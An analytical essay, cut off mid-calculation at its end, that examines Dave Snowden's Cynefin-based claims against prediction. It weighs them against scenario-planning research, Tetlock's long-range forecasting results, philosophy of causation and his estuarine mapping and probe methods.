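# Dave Snowden on prediction, scenario planning and forecasting in complex systems

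## Why Snowden says complex systems cannot be predicted

Dave Snowden, born in 1954, is a Welsh management consultant best known for Cynefin, a framework for deciding how to act in different kinds of situation. He took a philosophy degree at the University of Lancaster and later an MBA. He joined IBM in 1996, when it bought his employer, Data Sciences Ltd. There he worked on knowledge management, which means recording and sharing what an organisation's staff know, and in 1999 he began to develop Cynefin. He left IBM in 2004 and a year later founded the consultancy now called The Cynefin Company.

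Snowden argues that human systems such as markets and societies have tendencies but no fixed chain of cause and effect that would let anyone work out where they will end up. He concludes that long-range prediction and much scenario planning (writing several structured stories of possible futures to test or shape a strategy) mislead people, and that decision-makers should run small experiments they can recover from. His argument depends heavily on what he means by a complex system and on a claim about causation that he has worded in several ways over twenty years.

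### Complicated and complex situations

Cynefin (pronounced kuh-NEV-in, a Welsh word for habitat) sorts situations by how cause relates to effect into clear, complicated, complex and chaotic, with a fifth category for situations nobody has placed yet. The boundary between complicated and complex matters most for prediction. In a complicated situation, stable links between cause and effect exist, though it may take experts and time to find them. In a complex one, many parts interact, and people can explain the overall pattern afterwards but cannot predict it beforehand. In a 2023 interview on The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, Snowden borrowed a comparison from the late Paul Cilliers, an early writer on complexity. He likened a complicated system to an aircraft, which mechanics can take apart and put back together, and a complex one to mayonnaise.

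*The new dynamics of strategy* (2003), by Cynthia Kurtz and Snowden, is the fullest early statement of the theory. It argues that the lack of order in some situations has nothing to do with poor investigation or thin resources, so more data would not help. That claim would rule out prediction in principle. Snowden offered a looser test in an interview with Jim Rutt, published in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 11*. There, a situation counts as complex if the evidence supports conflicting ideas about what to do and nobody can settle the conflict in the time available. Because this test depends on what people know and how long they have, two analysts with different deadlines could classify the same market differently. It implies only that nobody can predict the outcome yet.

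Kurtz and Snowden also wrote that the value of Cynefin lies less in logical argument or empirical verification than in its effect on the people who use it. That standard suits a workshop tool better than it suits a claim about what can and cannot be known.

### From interacting parts to misleading targets

Kurtz and Snowden accept that the agents in a complex system affect one another, but say there are too many agents, and too many links among them, for anyone to classify or analyse. People are harder to analyse than ants. A person has several identities and moves between them. Members of a dissenting community, for example, may unite with the wider population when a common threat appears, so a modeller cannot tell in advance whether to model individuals, factions or the whole nation. People can also break rules or agree on new ones. Because they have language and modern communications,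 they react to patterns half a world away, while ants react to what is near them.

Because the parts of a complex system adapt, the system that produced last year's result has changed somewhat by this year. Snowden and Mary Boone argued in *A Leader's Framework for Decision Making*, a 2007 article for managers, that hindsight does not lead to foresight because the system and its surroundings keep changing. In an undated post for The Cynefin Company that lists seven things about complex systems, Snowden says more bluntly that the same thing will not happen twice. Kurtz and Snowden had earlier written, more carefully, that patterns may repeat for a time but nobody can be sure they will continue, because their sources are hidden and watching a system may disturb it. This claim is much easier to defend, since recessions and elections do recur, though never in identical form. Whether they are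 alike enough to learn from has to be checked case by case.

Snowden blames two habits for people's feeling that they understand such systems. The first is premature convergence, or settling on a pattern before the evidence supports it. Kurtz and Snowden illustrate it with a newspaper advertisement in which a skinhead seems to be running from the police, then seems about to rob a man with a briefcase, and finally pulls the man clear of a falling crate of building material. They add that someone in the man's position should usually run. The second habit relies on what they call retrospective coherence. Once a pattern has settled, the path to it looks logical, even though many other paths were possible and any of them would have looked just as logical afterwards.

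In a post on inclinations and dispositions for his firm, then called Cognitive Edge, Snowden argues that people who think they have found the cause of an outcome come to believe they can control it. So they set targets, and because careers depend on those targets, staff hit them whatever the side effects. He recalls managers at IBM who moved to a new business every year or two, met their targets and left before the consequences arrived. His alternative is to start from the present state of the system and see where it could go next. Kurtz and Snowden describe a group of West Point graduates whose final-year assignment was to run playtime at a kindergarten. They set objectives, prepared backup plans and produced chaos. Experienced teachers let the children play freely at first, then encouraged the patterns they liked and broke up the ones they did not.

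The story is an anecdote, and it is about control. The argument is weakest where Snowden moves, in the seven-point post, from the claim that aiming at an end point fails to the claim that "attempting to predict makes things worse not better". People can forecast without aiming at anything. Somebody who puts the chance of a recession next year at 30% has set no target and given no manager an incentive to cheat. A forecast can turn into a plan, and Snowden's complaint then applies to the plan.

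### What Snowden concedes

Snowden qualifies his position in the same seven-point post. He accepts that people can predict aspects of a complex system, and different aspects at different times, but "never the outcome of the whole system". He also accepts that simulation increases understanding, as long as nobody confuses it with prediction. Kurtz and Snowden used simulations to explore possibilities and generate ideas, but refused to use them to recommend a course of action. They also warned against thinking that everything is complex.

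People can also make a system predictable. Kurtz and Snowden say that humans can move a system from complexity into order and hold it there. In the episode 11 interview, Snowden's examples are traffic rules and operating theatres. A country that makes everyone drive on the left removes a lot of uncertainty about oncoming cars.

In *propensities 2*, a later post on the Cognitive Edge blog, Snowden divides the tendencies of a complex system into propensities and dispositions. Propensities are stable for now, and one can speak about them with high confidence. For example, knowing how someone was educated supports statements about that person with few exceptions. Dispositions shift more easily. The Cynefin wiki entry *Causality* accepts statements about the probability of evolutionary pathways and agrees that even a deeply entangled system contains some paths from cause to effect.

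Together, these points mean that the ban on prediction covers less than it first appeared to. A forecast normally says that a defined event will happen by a given date, usually with a probability attached. It therefore concerns one aspect of a society, and hardly anyone tries to forecast the outcome of a whole society. The ban still applies when the event depends on how nearly everything else turns out, as a country's form of government fifty years from now does, but it applies much less when the event depends on a few things that change slowly.

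### An urn that nobody can predict

A toy system helps show how much of the remaining claim rests on causation and how much on ordinary uncertainty. Neither the example nor the conclusions drawn from it are Snowden's.

An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn holds 100 balls. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn. Each red draw makes the next red draw more likely, much as a popular product attracts more buyers.

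What share of the 100 balls will be red? The probability of any particular sequence depends only on how many reds and blues it contains. Red, red, blue has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, which is 1/12, and red, blue, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. In general, a sequence with *r* red and *b* blue draws has probability

*r*! *b*! / (*r* + *b* + 1)!

and there are (*r* + *b*)! / (*r*! *b*!) such sequences. Multiply the two and nearly everything cancels, leaving 1/(*r* + *b* + 1). It takes 98 draws to reach 100 balls, so every red count from 1 to 99 has the same probability, 1/99. One red ball is as likely as fifty.

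At the start, the result is about as unpredictable as a result with 99 possible values can be. Running the urn again will probably give a quite different result. Yet the rule is causal at every step, nothing about it is hidden, and the probabilities are exact.

The urn also becomes more predictable as more balls are drawn. Suppose that eight of the first ten draws are red. The urn now holds nine red balls and three blue, and the expected share of red at any later point stays at 75%. The chance that red keeps its majority in the long run is about 97%, though its final share is still uncertain, with a 90% range from roughly 53% to 92%. This forecast is useful, and anyone could have made it after the tenth draw without knowing the later results.

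The urn also illustrates retrospective coherence. If it finishes with 80 red balls, a historian can correctly say that the early run of reds led to this result, but would be wrong to add that red was bound to win. The 2003 wording, in which the actual path was one of many, therefore fits the urn well, but the wording in the seven-point post, where people imply "past causality where there was none", does not.

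Adding one red ball at the start raises the expected share of red from 50% to 67%, but adding it when the urn holds 50 red and 50 blue raises the share only to about 50.5%. This supports Snowden, because a rule of the form "add a red ball and you gain so many points" is worthless, and a lesson copied from one urn to another at a different stage would mislead. But anyone who counts the balls first can calculate the effect exactly.

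### Are dispositions an alternative to causes?

Snowden argues that complex systems resist prediction because they are dispositional. On a slide from a talk in Brazil, Snowden (2014) writes that they have propensities and dispositions but "no linear material cause". The post on inclinations and dispositions adds that such a cause is absent at the level of the system, which instead has a dispositional state, a set of possible and plausible changes from which nobody can predict a future state.

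Many philosophers would find the contrast between dispositions and causes strange. Chakravartty's (2016) review of *Getting Causes from Powers* begins by calling disposition "a quintessentially causal concept". The book, by Stephen Mumford and Rani Lill Anjum, builds a theory of causation from dispositions, and Cynefin practitioners quote the pair. Mumford and Anjum do deny, however, that causes guarantee their effects. *A Powerful Theory of Causation* (Anjum and Mumford, 2010) gives the example of a heater that can bring a room to 25 degrees in an hour. If a refrigeration unit runs at the same time, the room may reach only 15, even though the heater works just as hard. When the heater runs alone, it causes the warmth but does not necessitate it, because something else could have interfered.

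Anjum and Mumford argue that even if the absence of interfering factors is counted as part of the cause, no finished list of factors would guarantee the effect, because a further interferer always remains possible. Glynn (2012), in a review of *Getting Causes from Powers*, has reservations about its claims that cause and effect are simultaneous and that vectors are a fruitful way to represent causes, but counts its discussion of necessary connection among the interesting contributions. That discussion bears on Snowden because, if it is right, "dispositional" describes how causes work everywhere, in aircraft as much as in mayonnaise, and so cannot distinguish complex systems from others.

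Calling a system dispositional does not rule out assigning probabilities to it. Snowden says he borrows "propensity" loosely from Karl Popper, who developed propensities as an account of what probabilities are. An urn with nine red balls and three blue has a propensity of 75% to yield red on the next draw. But Anjum and Mumford, in *Powers, Causation and Probability*, distinguish powers that are probabilistic from powers that are not, and they reject the idea that to cause something is simply to raise its probability. One therefore has to examine the particular system to see whether a probability can be given.

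In a post about health research for The Cynefin Company, Snowden says that researchers can measure the current state of a system and its dispositions but cannot make accurate statements about the future. He is right, even about the urn, if "accurate" means certain. But if it means well calibrated, so that events given a 75% chance happen about three times in four, he is wrong about the urn, because measuring its disposition is the same as making the forecast. Anyone who ranks one change as more plausible than another, and acts on the ranking, has made a rough judgement of likelihood, even if they prefer to speak of plausibility instead of probability, as the wiki's contributors do.

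Snowden could reply that he never denied causality itself, only linear causality at the level of the whole system. The wiki entry defines "linear" to mean that the right input fixes the output and that everything at the higher level comes from the level below. That position is defensible, and the extra red ball with its varying effect illustrates it. But in the 2023 interview he went further, telling Rutt that a complex system has no causality in any meaningful sense of the word. Taken literally, that would undermine his own advice to try small experiments, since an experiment is useful only if it can cause a response.

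His other, stronger reply is that the urn's two colours and one rule are fixed, whereas people in human systems create new possibilities, the equivalent of new colours, and change the rule. The wiki illustrates new possibilities with an example from evolution. Feathers that had developed for warmth, and possibly for display, turned out to help falling dinosaurs glide, which is how flight began. A forecaster listing future uses for feathers beforehand would not have included flight. The rule can change too. If someone decides, after eight red draws in ten, that each ball drawn should bring in a ball of the *other* colour, the share of red will drift back towards 50%. The earlier expectation of 75% will then be far too high, even though it was calculated correctly.

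I think this is the real disagreement, and no theory of causation settles it. A forecaster can reserve some probability for "none of the above" and some for a change of rules. These estimates come from judgement and past cases, not from a known set of outcomes with known odds. They may still be good, depending on how often the rules change, how far ahead the forecaster is looking and how narrow the question is.

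### Constraints and magnets

Snowden's later wording draws on the philosopher Alicia Juarrero. In a post for The Cynefin Company, he credits her with the distinction between governing and enabling constraints that Cynefin uses. Governing constraints, such as rules and procedures, contain a system, and Cynefin associates them with order. In complex systems, enabling constraints connect the parts and let patterns form without dictating which ones. During the pandemic lockdowns, he wrote in another post for the company that people can both know and manage constraints, and that he would keep the idea of modulation "as an alternative to causality".

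In *Context Changes Everything*, Juarrero (2023) rejects the belief that only forceful impacts are causes and argues that constraints are causes too. Snowden instead contrasts constraints with causality, a choice of vocabulary that her work does not require.

Snowden's favourite illustration of modulation, which he used again in the 2023 interview, is a set of magnets around some iron discs. He says he can predict what the discs will do if he changes none of the magnets, or one or two, but not if he changes three. He compares this to the three-body problem in physics, the difficulty of calculating how three bodies move under one another's gravity. The comparison weakens his case, because the three-body problem is entirely causal and astronomers can calculate such motions quite well over short periods. The magnets do illustrate his practical point that someone who controls enough of them,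 and sees the results in real time, can influence where the discs go, while someone with too few magnets or slow feedback will fail. Predictability then depends on how many constraints a person controls and how far ahead they need to see, which is hard to reconcile with his insistence elsewhere that a sharp phase change separates order from complexity, like the one between ice and water.

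## The case against scenario planning and long-range forecasts

Snowden aims much of his case against prediction at scenario planning. This is odd in one respect, because most scenario planners say they do not predict anything. Whether his criticism applies depends on what people do during a scenario exercise and with its results.

### How a scenario exercise runs

*Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) traces scenario planning to the French government, the RAND Corporation and the US military in the 1950s. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business, and Shell planner Pierre Wack became its best-known advocate. The magazine strategy+business dates Shell's first major scenario event to a 1972 report. Oil prices jumped the next year, Shell did better than its rivals, and its chief executive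 credited the scenarios. By 1981, 38% of Fortune 1000 companies said they used the method, according to *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014).

A scenario planning exercise usually starts with a decision that will matter for years, such as where to build a port. The team interviews people inside and outside the organisation and lists the forces that could change its surroundings, such as politics, technology and climate. It then picks the most important uncertainties. In one standard version, it picks two and crosses them. Dave Pollard, on his blog How to Save the World, describes a project that crossed good or bad economic outcomes with high or low volatility. This gives four combinations, and the team writes a story about how the world arrived at each one.

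In 1997, for example, Singapore's government wrote a story called "Hotel Singapore", about a rich, cosmopolitan city to which few residents felt attached. In another, "A Home Divided", people identified strongly with their own communities and only weakly with the nation. Singapore's Public Service Division explains in *Conversations for the Future* (2011) that officials had been watching geopolitics and the economy closely but paying less attention to national identity.

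Managers then test their plans against each story. A railway line that looks useful in all four is a safer investment than a line that looks useful in only one. Finally, the team agrees on signs that would suggest a particular story is coming true, and on what to do if they appear.

### Where Snowden thinks it goes wrong

Snowden set out his objections most fully in "Think anew, act anew", an essay for Cognitive Edge. One objection is that the people running a workshop can skew its results. He recalls a session led by one of the field's leading practitioners, whose staff wrote up each small group's discussion. Most participants thought the write-ups resembled the sample results the firm had already shown them more than their own discussions. He adds that one idea can dominate a whole workshop, especially if a powerful person proposes it.

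The group may then settle too early on a few outcomes, which is the premature convergence Snowden warns about elsewhere. He sees this risk both when a team fills in a ready-made structure and when it clusters its ideas and discards most of them. Pollard's project shows how easily this happens, because he and his colleague assumed that the real economy would end up somewhere inside their four corners. That is nearly true by definition for the two variables on the axes, but it doesn't help a business anticipate changes in any other variable.

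Snowden argues that once an organisation commits to its scenarios, it filters out events that fit none of them. People watch for the agreed signs and miss weak signals, the early, faint signs of other changes. Factions also start to use the scenarios to promote their pet goals.

Snowden's last objection is that scenario planning barely changes operational decisions. He quotes a remark, supposedly by a Shell executive, that the scenario team was bright but its work made little difference to the company's key decisions. As a general manager before he joined IBM, he found that people valued the process but it had little effect on operational decisions, even in the next budget round. He admits that this evidence is anecdotal too.

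Snowden judges scenario planning more harshly in some posts than in others. In the seven-point post for The Cynefin Company, he calls it "a sure fire way" for managers to fall into every trap on his list. In *Scenarios*, a May 2008 post for The Cynefin Company, he grants it "some utility, but also severe dangers". In "Think anew, act anew", he calls it useful within limits and says he does not oppose it as such. There he praises sessions that helped frightened people imagine a different future, and says national scenarios in Singapore have informed policy. He also prefers military scenarios, which cover a single campaign against an intelligent opponent and which officers take seriously.

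The dates do not establish that Snowden's position softened gradually. The essay appeared around March 2009. Social Media Today described it as recent when reporting on a webinar that Snowden, in *Horizon scanning webinar*, had announced for Thursday 19 March. That date fell on a Thursday in 2009 and next in 2015, but Pollard, writing a week after the essay appeared, placed December 2006 "a couple of years ago", which rules out 2015. The seven-point post is undated, so it could be Snowden's earliest or latest writing on the subject.

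### Is the evidence only anecdotal?

Snowden complained in the May 2008 post that although consultants had made a lot of money from scenarios, he could find only two good case studies, Shell and South Africa. The South African case is Mont Fleur, an exercise held as apartheid was ending. Ethik und Militär's *Transformative Scenario Planning* (2018) describes how the organisers recruited 22 politicians, businesspeople, trade unionists, academics and activists, black and white, from left and right. Asked only what could happen, rather than what would or should, they talked freely and came up with 30 stories. This is evidence of a good conversation among people who might not otherwise have had one, but it does not show how South Africa would have fared without the exercise.

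Snowden was close to right about the state of the research. Paul Schoemaker, one of scenario planning's most cited advocates, had called the evidence for its usefulness "anecdotal" in 2004. When Phadnis and colleagues searched the literature a decade later, they found only three experiments on managerial judgement, all with students. In one, MBA students gave wider ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios, which suggests that they had become less confident. In another, which had a control group, psychology undergraduates became more confident in forecasts up to 50 years ahead. The third found that scenarios made people less influenced by how a choice was worded. A field study linked scenario planning with faster growth and higher profits, but successful companies may have more money to spend on planning.

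Phadnis and colleagues then ran three field experiments in workshops where American transport agencies were choosing real investments for the next 30 years. Experts gave their recommendations before seeing any scenarios. They then spent the morning working on one scenario and the afternoon seeing how other groups had judged the same investments in other scenarios.

In the first two workshops, most individual judgements (55% in one and 69% in the other) changed between an online survey a few days beforehand and the end of the workshop. Overall confidence did not change, so a day of scenario work did not reduce any overconfidence. In the second workshop, held at an ocean port, average confidence was 81% both before and after.

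In the third workshop, 27 experts chose strategies for 13 types of infrastructure, from border crossings to highways. The share of answers favouring the least flexible option, a commitment to specific projects, fell from 65% before the workshop to 50% afterwards, while support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. This is the best evidence against Snowden's claim that scenarios do not change decisions. However, there was no control group, and the experts were not accountable for their recommendations. The statistical test also treated the 27 experts' 351 answers as independent, so the result is probably less certain than it looks.

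The morning sessions give Snowden some support. After working with a single scenario, experts who changed their minds tended to move towards investments their group had judged useful in that scenario and away from those it had judged wasteful, even though nobody had told them the scenario was likely. In the port workshop, experts who had started out certain changed only 37% of their judgements, compared with 71% overall. Scenarios may therefore affect confident senior managers least.

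More recent cases are mixed. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study of climate scenarios at 24 large Australian companies, which found that many treated them as a box-ticking exercise for disclosure and that only some could show concrete changes in investment or business model. They also describe NASA's Johnson Space Center, where planners wrote three scenarios after a new director asked for a twenty-year strategy in 2005. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own. SpaceX, a private company, has flown NASA astronauts since 2020. The scenarios had raised a possibility that the leaders dismissed because of their existing beliefs. The rejected idea that the centre should link NASA with commercial and foreign partners later spread and led to new alliances, according to the study of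 the centre, whose lead researcher had spent more than thirty years at NASA.

Snowden's statement that the evidence for scenario planning was largely anecdotal is out of date, since there are now a handful of experiments on judgement. But these experiments do not show that organisations using scenarios end up better off, so Chermack and colleagues, who include Schoemaker and Phadnis, go too far when they now write of the method's "proven advantages".

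### The practitioners' reply

Scenario planners answer the charge that they cannot predict by saying that they do not try to. Ramirez, Lang and Peterson (2021), in *Seven Sure-fire Ways to Do Scenario Planning Badly*, list pretending that scenarios foretell the future as one of the seven. A scenario for 2040, they write, is meant to help people now by giving them other ways to see their situation. On this view, nobody should judge scenarios by what happened later. The three also refuse to assign probabilities to scenarios, because they think probabilities are unusable under radical uncertainty.

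This answers some of Snowden's criticism and shows how much the two sides agree on. Chermack and colleagues concede that people can at best "predict some elements of the future but not its overall gestalt", which is close to what Snowden says about aspects and whole systems. But it does not answer his worry that scenarios narrow people's view. Three or four vivid stories can take up a board's attention even if everyone agrees that they are not forecasts. Pollard reviewed three scenarios for 2005 that the consultant Peter Schwartz published in *The Art of the Long View*, and found that they had overestimated the world's willingness to act on global warming, underestimated war and political upheaval, and left out anything like the internet. If the aim was to widen people's view of what could happen, leaving out the internet was a failure, even though the scenarios were not meant as predictions.

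Ramirez and colleagues also blame bad results on bad practice. They point out that anyone can call themselves a scenario planner and that demand has outgrown the supply of competent ones. Snowden had dismissed this defence in 2008, arguing that a useful technique should not depend entirely on who runs it. He has a point, but surgery is useful even though it depends heavily on the surgeon. Telling good practice from bad before the results are in is a harder problem, and Chermack and colleagues acknowledge that the field lacks standard, objective criteria for the quality of scenarios.

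Singapore's government heard the arguments for and against scenario planning and kept using it. Its defence ministry began using scenarios in the late 1980s, and since 1997 ministries have had to review their strategies against the national scenarios. Officials later tied scenarios to the annual budget cycle, so the complaint that scenario work doesn't affect operations applies less there than at Snowden's old company.

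The scenarios did not anticipate the Asian financial crisis of 1997, the attacks of September 2001 or the SARS epidemic of 2003. Peter Ho, who later headed the civil service, thought the method relied too much on extending current trends. A national exercise also took about two years and left little room for updates. Officials behind the Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning (RAHS) programme, launched in 2004, added in its 2008 book that relying heavily on scenarios may lead people to expect events to unfold as predicted. Ho credits Cynefin with helping him to see why governing had become harder. The government added tools to search for weak signals and later called the combination "Scenario Planning Plus".

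This verdict on scenarios is more favourable than the one in Snowden's harshest post, and it comes from people he had influenced. Singapore's Public Service Division also attributes the remaining failures less to the methods than to human cognition, complexity and poor incentives to prepare for surprises. If that is right, replacing one method with another will not help much. An official who will leave office before a problem arrives has the same reason to ignore a weak signal as a scenario. But Singapore is a single case with no comparison, and its officials were judging their own work.

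### Forecasts over 25 years

Forecasters, unlike scenario planners, claim to predict, so researchers can test their predictions directly. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent decades scoring such forecasts. On episode 11 of The Jim Rutt Show, Snowden criticised the assumption that people should be able to "forecast or backcast to a future state" (backcasting means starting from an imagined future and working out the steps that lead there).

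In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) correct the common belief that Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) showed experts to be no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. The book found that experts had trouble beating both well-informed people from other fields and simple extrapolation from past frequencies. Their accuracy fell as events became more distant, at a rate that depended on the topic. But the book had no data that bore directly on whether forecasts beyond five years are futile.

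Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, later won a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, and studied what makes forecasters better. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the best forecasters thought more open-mindedly, trained in probability, worked in teams and spent more time updating their forecasts. A forecast that somebody revises whenever news arrives is less likely to keep an organisation from noticing change than a scenario its board approved two years ago.

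The 2023 study revisited questions that Tetlock had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also judged whether particular borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues chose these topics to give forecasters a fair chance, since such things change slowly and have known causes. They accept that nobody could predict who would be the American president 25 years ahead.

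Forecasts of this kind do not require anyone to foresee a path. If an event has a probability *f* of happening each year, and the years are independent, the probability that it happens at least once in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

so a 1% annual risk becomes 63.4% over a century. This starts from a present tendency, much as Snowden recommends. It works only while the annual risk stays roughly the same, or while the forecaster can guess how it will change, and here he would expect trouble.

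Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, so lower scores are better. The table gives averages over all three time horizons. Its third column shows what someone would have scored by knowing in advance how often such events would happen overall and forecasting that probability every time.

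| Forecasters | Average Brier score | Score from the overall frequency | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.034 | 0.078 | 0.002 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.057 | 0.076 | 0.003 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.097 | 0.128 | 0.002 |
| Borders, others | 0.092 | 0.128 | 0.002 |

Every group beat the frequencies in the third column, which no real forecaster could have known. Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders. The forecasts were also well calibrated, as stated probabilities typically differed from actual frequencies by about five percentage points. This was easier to achieve because most of the events never happened and 65% of all the forecasts were zero.

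Forecast error grew with time on both topics, two and a half times as fast for borders as for the nuclear questions. Some of that growth was unrelated to skill. Only one of the 42 nuclear cases had changed status after five years, against five after 25, so a person who always answered "no change" would have seen their Brier score worsen from 0.02 to 0.12. The nuclear specialists beat that benchmark by wide margins at both 10 and 25 years.

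Accuracy faded slowly on the other topic, but most of the forecasters' advantage on borders seems to have disappeared by 25 years. The study's trend lines imply a score of roughly 0.16 at that point, while someone who knew that 23% of the borders would change could have scored 0.17. These figures are rough because they come from rounded coefficients.

The nuclear result is based on only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, two of which tested weapons in the same year. It also reflects only one course of history. The specialists' advantage grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, and disappeared when they assumed a nuclear war had occurred. Snowden's point that many other paths were possible therefore applies to scoring forecasters as well as to historians' accounts.

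More evidence of this kind is hard to find. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, reviewed old long-range forecasts and found many too imprecise to score. Even good forecasters do not converge on some questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, had specialists and successful generalist forecasters discuss threats to humanity for four months, and neither group changed the other's views much.

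This evidence supports the weaker form of Snowden's argument better than the stronger one. In "Think anew, act anew" he agrees with Seneca that trying to anticipate future events is a waste of time. That would be true only if forecasts lost all their accuracy within the period that decision-makers care about, and forecasts about nuclear weapons did not. His advice to avoid betting everything on one expected future requires only that accuracy fades at a rate that is hard to know beforehand, and Tetlock's results support that. In a later post for The Cynefin Company, Snowden wrote that foresight should establish which propensities people can know and "within what range of certainty", which is much how a well-calibrated forecaster would describe the job.

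## Probes, safe-to-fail experiments and monitoring of the present

Snowden wants people to act on a complex system in small ways to see how it responds, and to watch it for early signs of change, instead of forecasting. These small actions are called probes, and a probe is safe to fail if people can reverse it and survive its failure. In *A Leader's Framework for Decision Making*, Snowden and Boone (2007) tell leaders to "probe first, then sense, and then respond".

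Snowden and Rancati (2021) give more detailed instructions in a field guide to managing crises, written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. *Estuarine framework*, a Cynefin wiki page about Snowden's current mapping method, also gives more detailed instructions.

### Mapping the present

Estuarine mapping is named after the mouth of a tidal river, where a granite cliff rarely needs checking but a sandbank can shift daily. Snowden describes it in The Cynefin Company's *Cynefin St David’s 2023 1 of 2* (2023) as an extension of an exercise in the field guide. A group first lists everything that influences its situation, including people, rules, habits and rituals. It then places each item on a grid by the time and energy (effort, resources or people) needed to change it.

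In an invented example, a town library is losing visitors. Changing the building would take years and a lot of money, so it goes in the top right corner, behind a line marking what the staff must treat as fixed. The opening hours go just outside that line, among the things other people could change, because the council sets them. The bottom left corner is for things that could change quickly and with little effort. The method treats these as warnings rather than easy wins. If the homework club depends on one volunteer, it could disappear next week, and the staff may need to make it more secure before they do anything else. Most of their work is on things between the two corners, such as the layout of the ground floor.

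When people disagree about where an item belongs, the recommended response is to break it into smaller parts. For example, they might split a library's "opening hours" into the weekday timetable, which only the council can change, and one late evening a month, which the librarian can try.

Every position on the map is also a prediction, although Snowden presents the map as a picture of the present. Anyone who says the layout would take two weeks and little effort to change is forecasting what will happen if the staff try. These forecasts are short-range and concern one item at a time, so they fit Snowden's concession that people can predict aspects of a complex system. The group could easily score them by writing down its estimates and comparing them with what happened.

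### From the map to experiments

Snowden and Rancati give the group three questions to answer before it acts: what it can change, which of those changes it can monitor, and for which of those it can quickly amplify a success or limit a failure. To answer them, the library staff have to decide beforehand what would count as success or failure and what they would do in each case. Moving the front desk passes all three tests, but selling half the books fails the last one because the staff could not get them back.

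Even a small probe may not be safe to fail. The field guide's example of unintended consequences is the 102 cane toads introduced into Australia in 1935, which failed to control the beetles they were meant to control and badly damaged native wildlife.

The staff then run several probes at the same time. If each of five probes independently has a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The staff put more effort into the probes that work and stop the others. Snowden and Rancati also suggest appointing a "wrecking crew" of mavericks and troublemakers to look for side effects before and after a decision.

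The effects of parallel probes can be hard to tell apart. If visits rise after the library moves its desk, opens late and lets teenagers redecorate a room, the staff may not know which change helped, or whether a new bus route did. A randomised trial would address this with a comparison group. Snowden and Rancati accept that a team must act on incomplete evidence, and they do not seek results that apply everywhere. But even a team that cares only about its own library has to know which probe to strengthen.

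The staff would measure progress by direction, asking whether things were improving, how fast, and with how much effort, rather than aiming for 10,000 visits a month. Snowden and Rancati would have them collect visitors' stories and ask what they could do tomorrow to get more good ones and fewer bad ones. If the state they want is far off, they would move to a nearby one first and look again. This leaves room for discoveries, such as learning that teenagers come for the quiet.

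However, the field guide also proposes using these measures as key performance indicators. Snowden's complaint about targets would then apply to them, because a manager whose promotion depends on the direction of the stories has a reason to collect favorable ones.

### Kindergartens and success stories

The West Point graduates who tried to plan a kindergarten's playtime did not probe first. Kurtz and Snowden write that very clever teachers, by contrast, "seed the space" so that the patterns they want are more likely to emerge. A teacher might put blocks in one corner and costumes in another, then remove whichever leads to a fight. In Snowden and Boone's terms, the costumes are an attractor, something that draws people in, and a rule against hitting is a barrier.

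Kurtz and Snowden give no source for the story, and the contest was unfair because the experienced teachers had run many playtimes and the graduates presumably had not. The teachers knew roughly what small children would do with a box of costumes, so their improvisation worked partly because they were good at short-range prediction. A better test would compare teachers who planned with equally experienced teachers who probed.

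Snowden and Boone's business examples have a different weakness. Pierre Omidyar put an auction page on his personal website in 1995, and it became eBay. Somebody tried selling a car there, and car sales took off. 3M let researchers spend 15% of their time on whatever interested them, and one result was the Post-it note. These are all famous successes picked out afterwards, and many similar probes may have led nowhere. Snowden calls this problem retrospective coherence.

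Their most useful example is the Plexus Institute's work in hospitals, which encouraged people to discuss solutions already working inside their own organisation. The resulting changes in behaviour cut hospital-acquired infections "by as much as 50%". This is at least a measured outcome, although "as much as" suggests the best result rather than the typical one.

### SenseMaker and anticipatory awareness

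For monitoring, Snowden relies on SenseMaker, software that grew out of counter-terrorism projects for DARPA, the US military's research agency. People record a short story about an experience and label it themselves, so no analyst has to guess what they meant. The software plots the labelled stories on a map. A dense cluster shows that many people describe their situation in a similar way, and a few dots far from the cluster may be a weak signal. Groups can also use the stories to make an estuarine map, which separates the stable parts of a situation from the changeable ones.

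In Malmö, Sweden, 40 young people on work placements collected stories from across the city. The project gathered more than 5,000 stories in the first two months of its second year. The field guide does not say whether any of the stories gave the city an early warning that proved correct.

Snowden and Rancati want observers to report independently, before talking to one another. They cite an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The last case included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 83% of the radiologists missed it. They add, without citing a source, that the other four changed their minds after talking to the majority.

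In a December 2014 post for The Cynefin Company, Snowden wrote that monitoring should alert decision-makers when a change has become plausible enough to "reward attention". He compared this to a long drive, during which people are barely aware of what they are doing until something happens ahead and they suddenly pay attention. He calls being alerted in this way anticipatory awareness, a phrase he developed with the psychologist Gary Klein while they were working in Singapore. He noted that people may put up with many false alarms in cancer detection, but have a different tolerance for them when making a major investment.

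### How often would an alert be right?

Snowden gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose an organisation watches 1,000 situations, of which 10 are about to shift. Its monitor catches nine of the 10, but also raises a false alarm for 5% of the other 990, which is 49.5 on average. The share of alerts that are right is therefore

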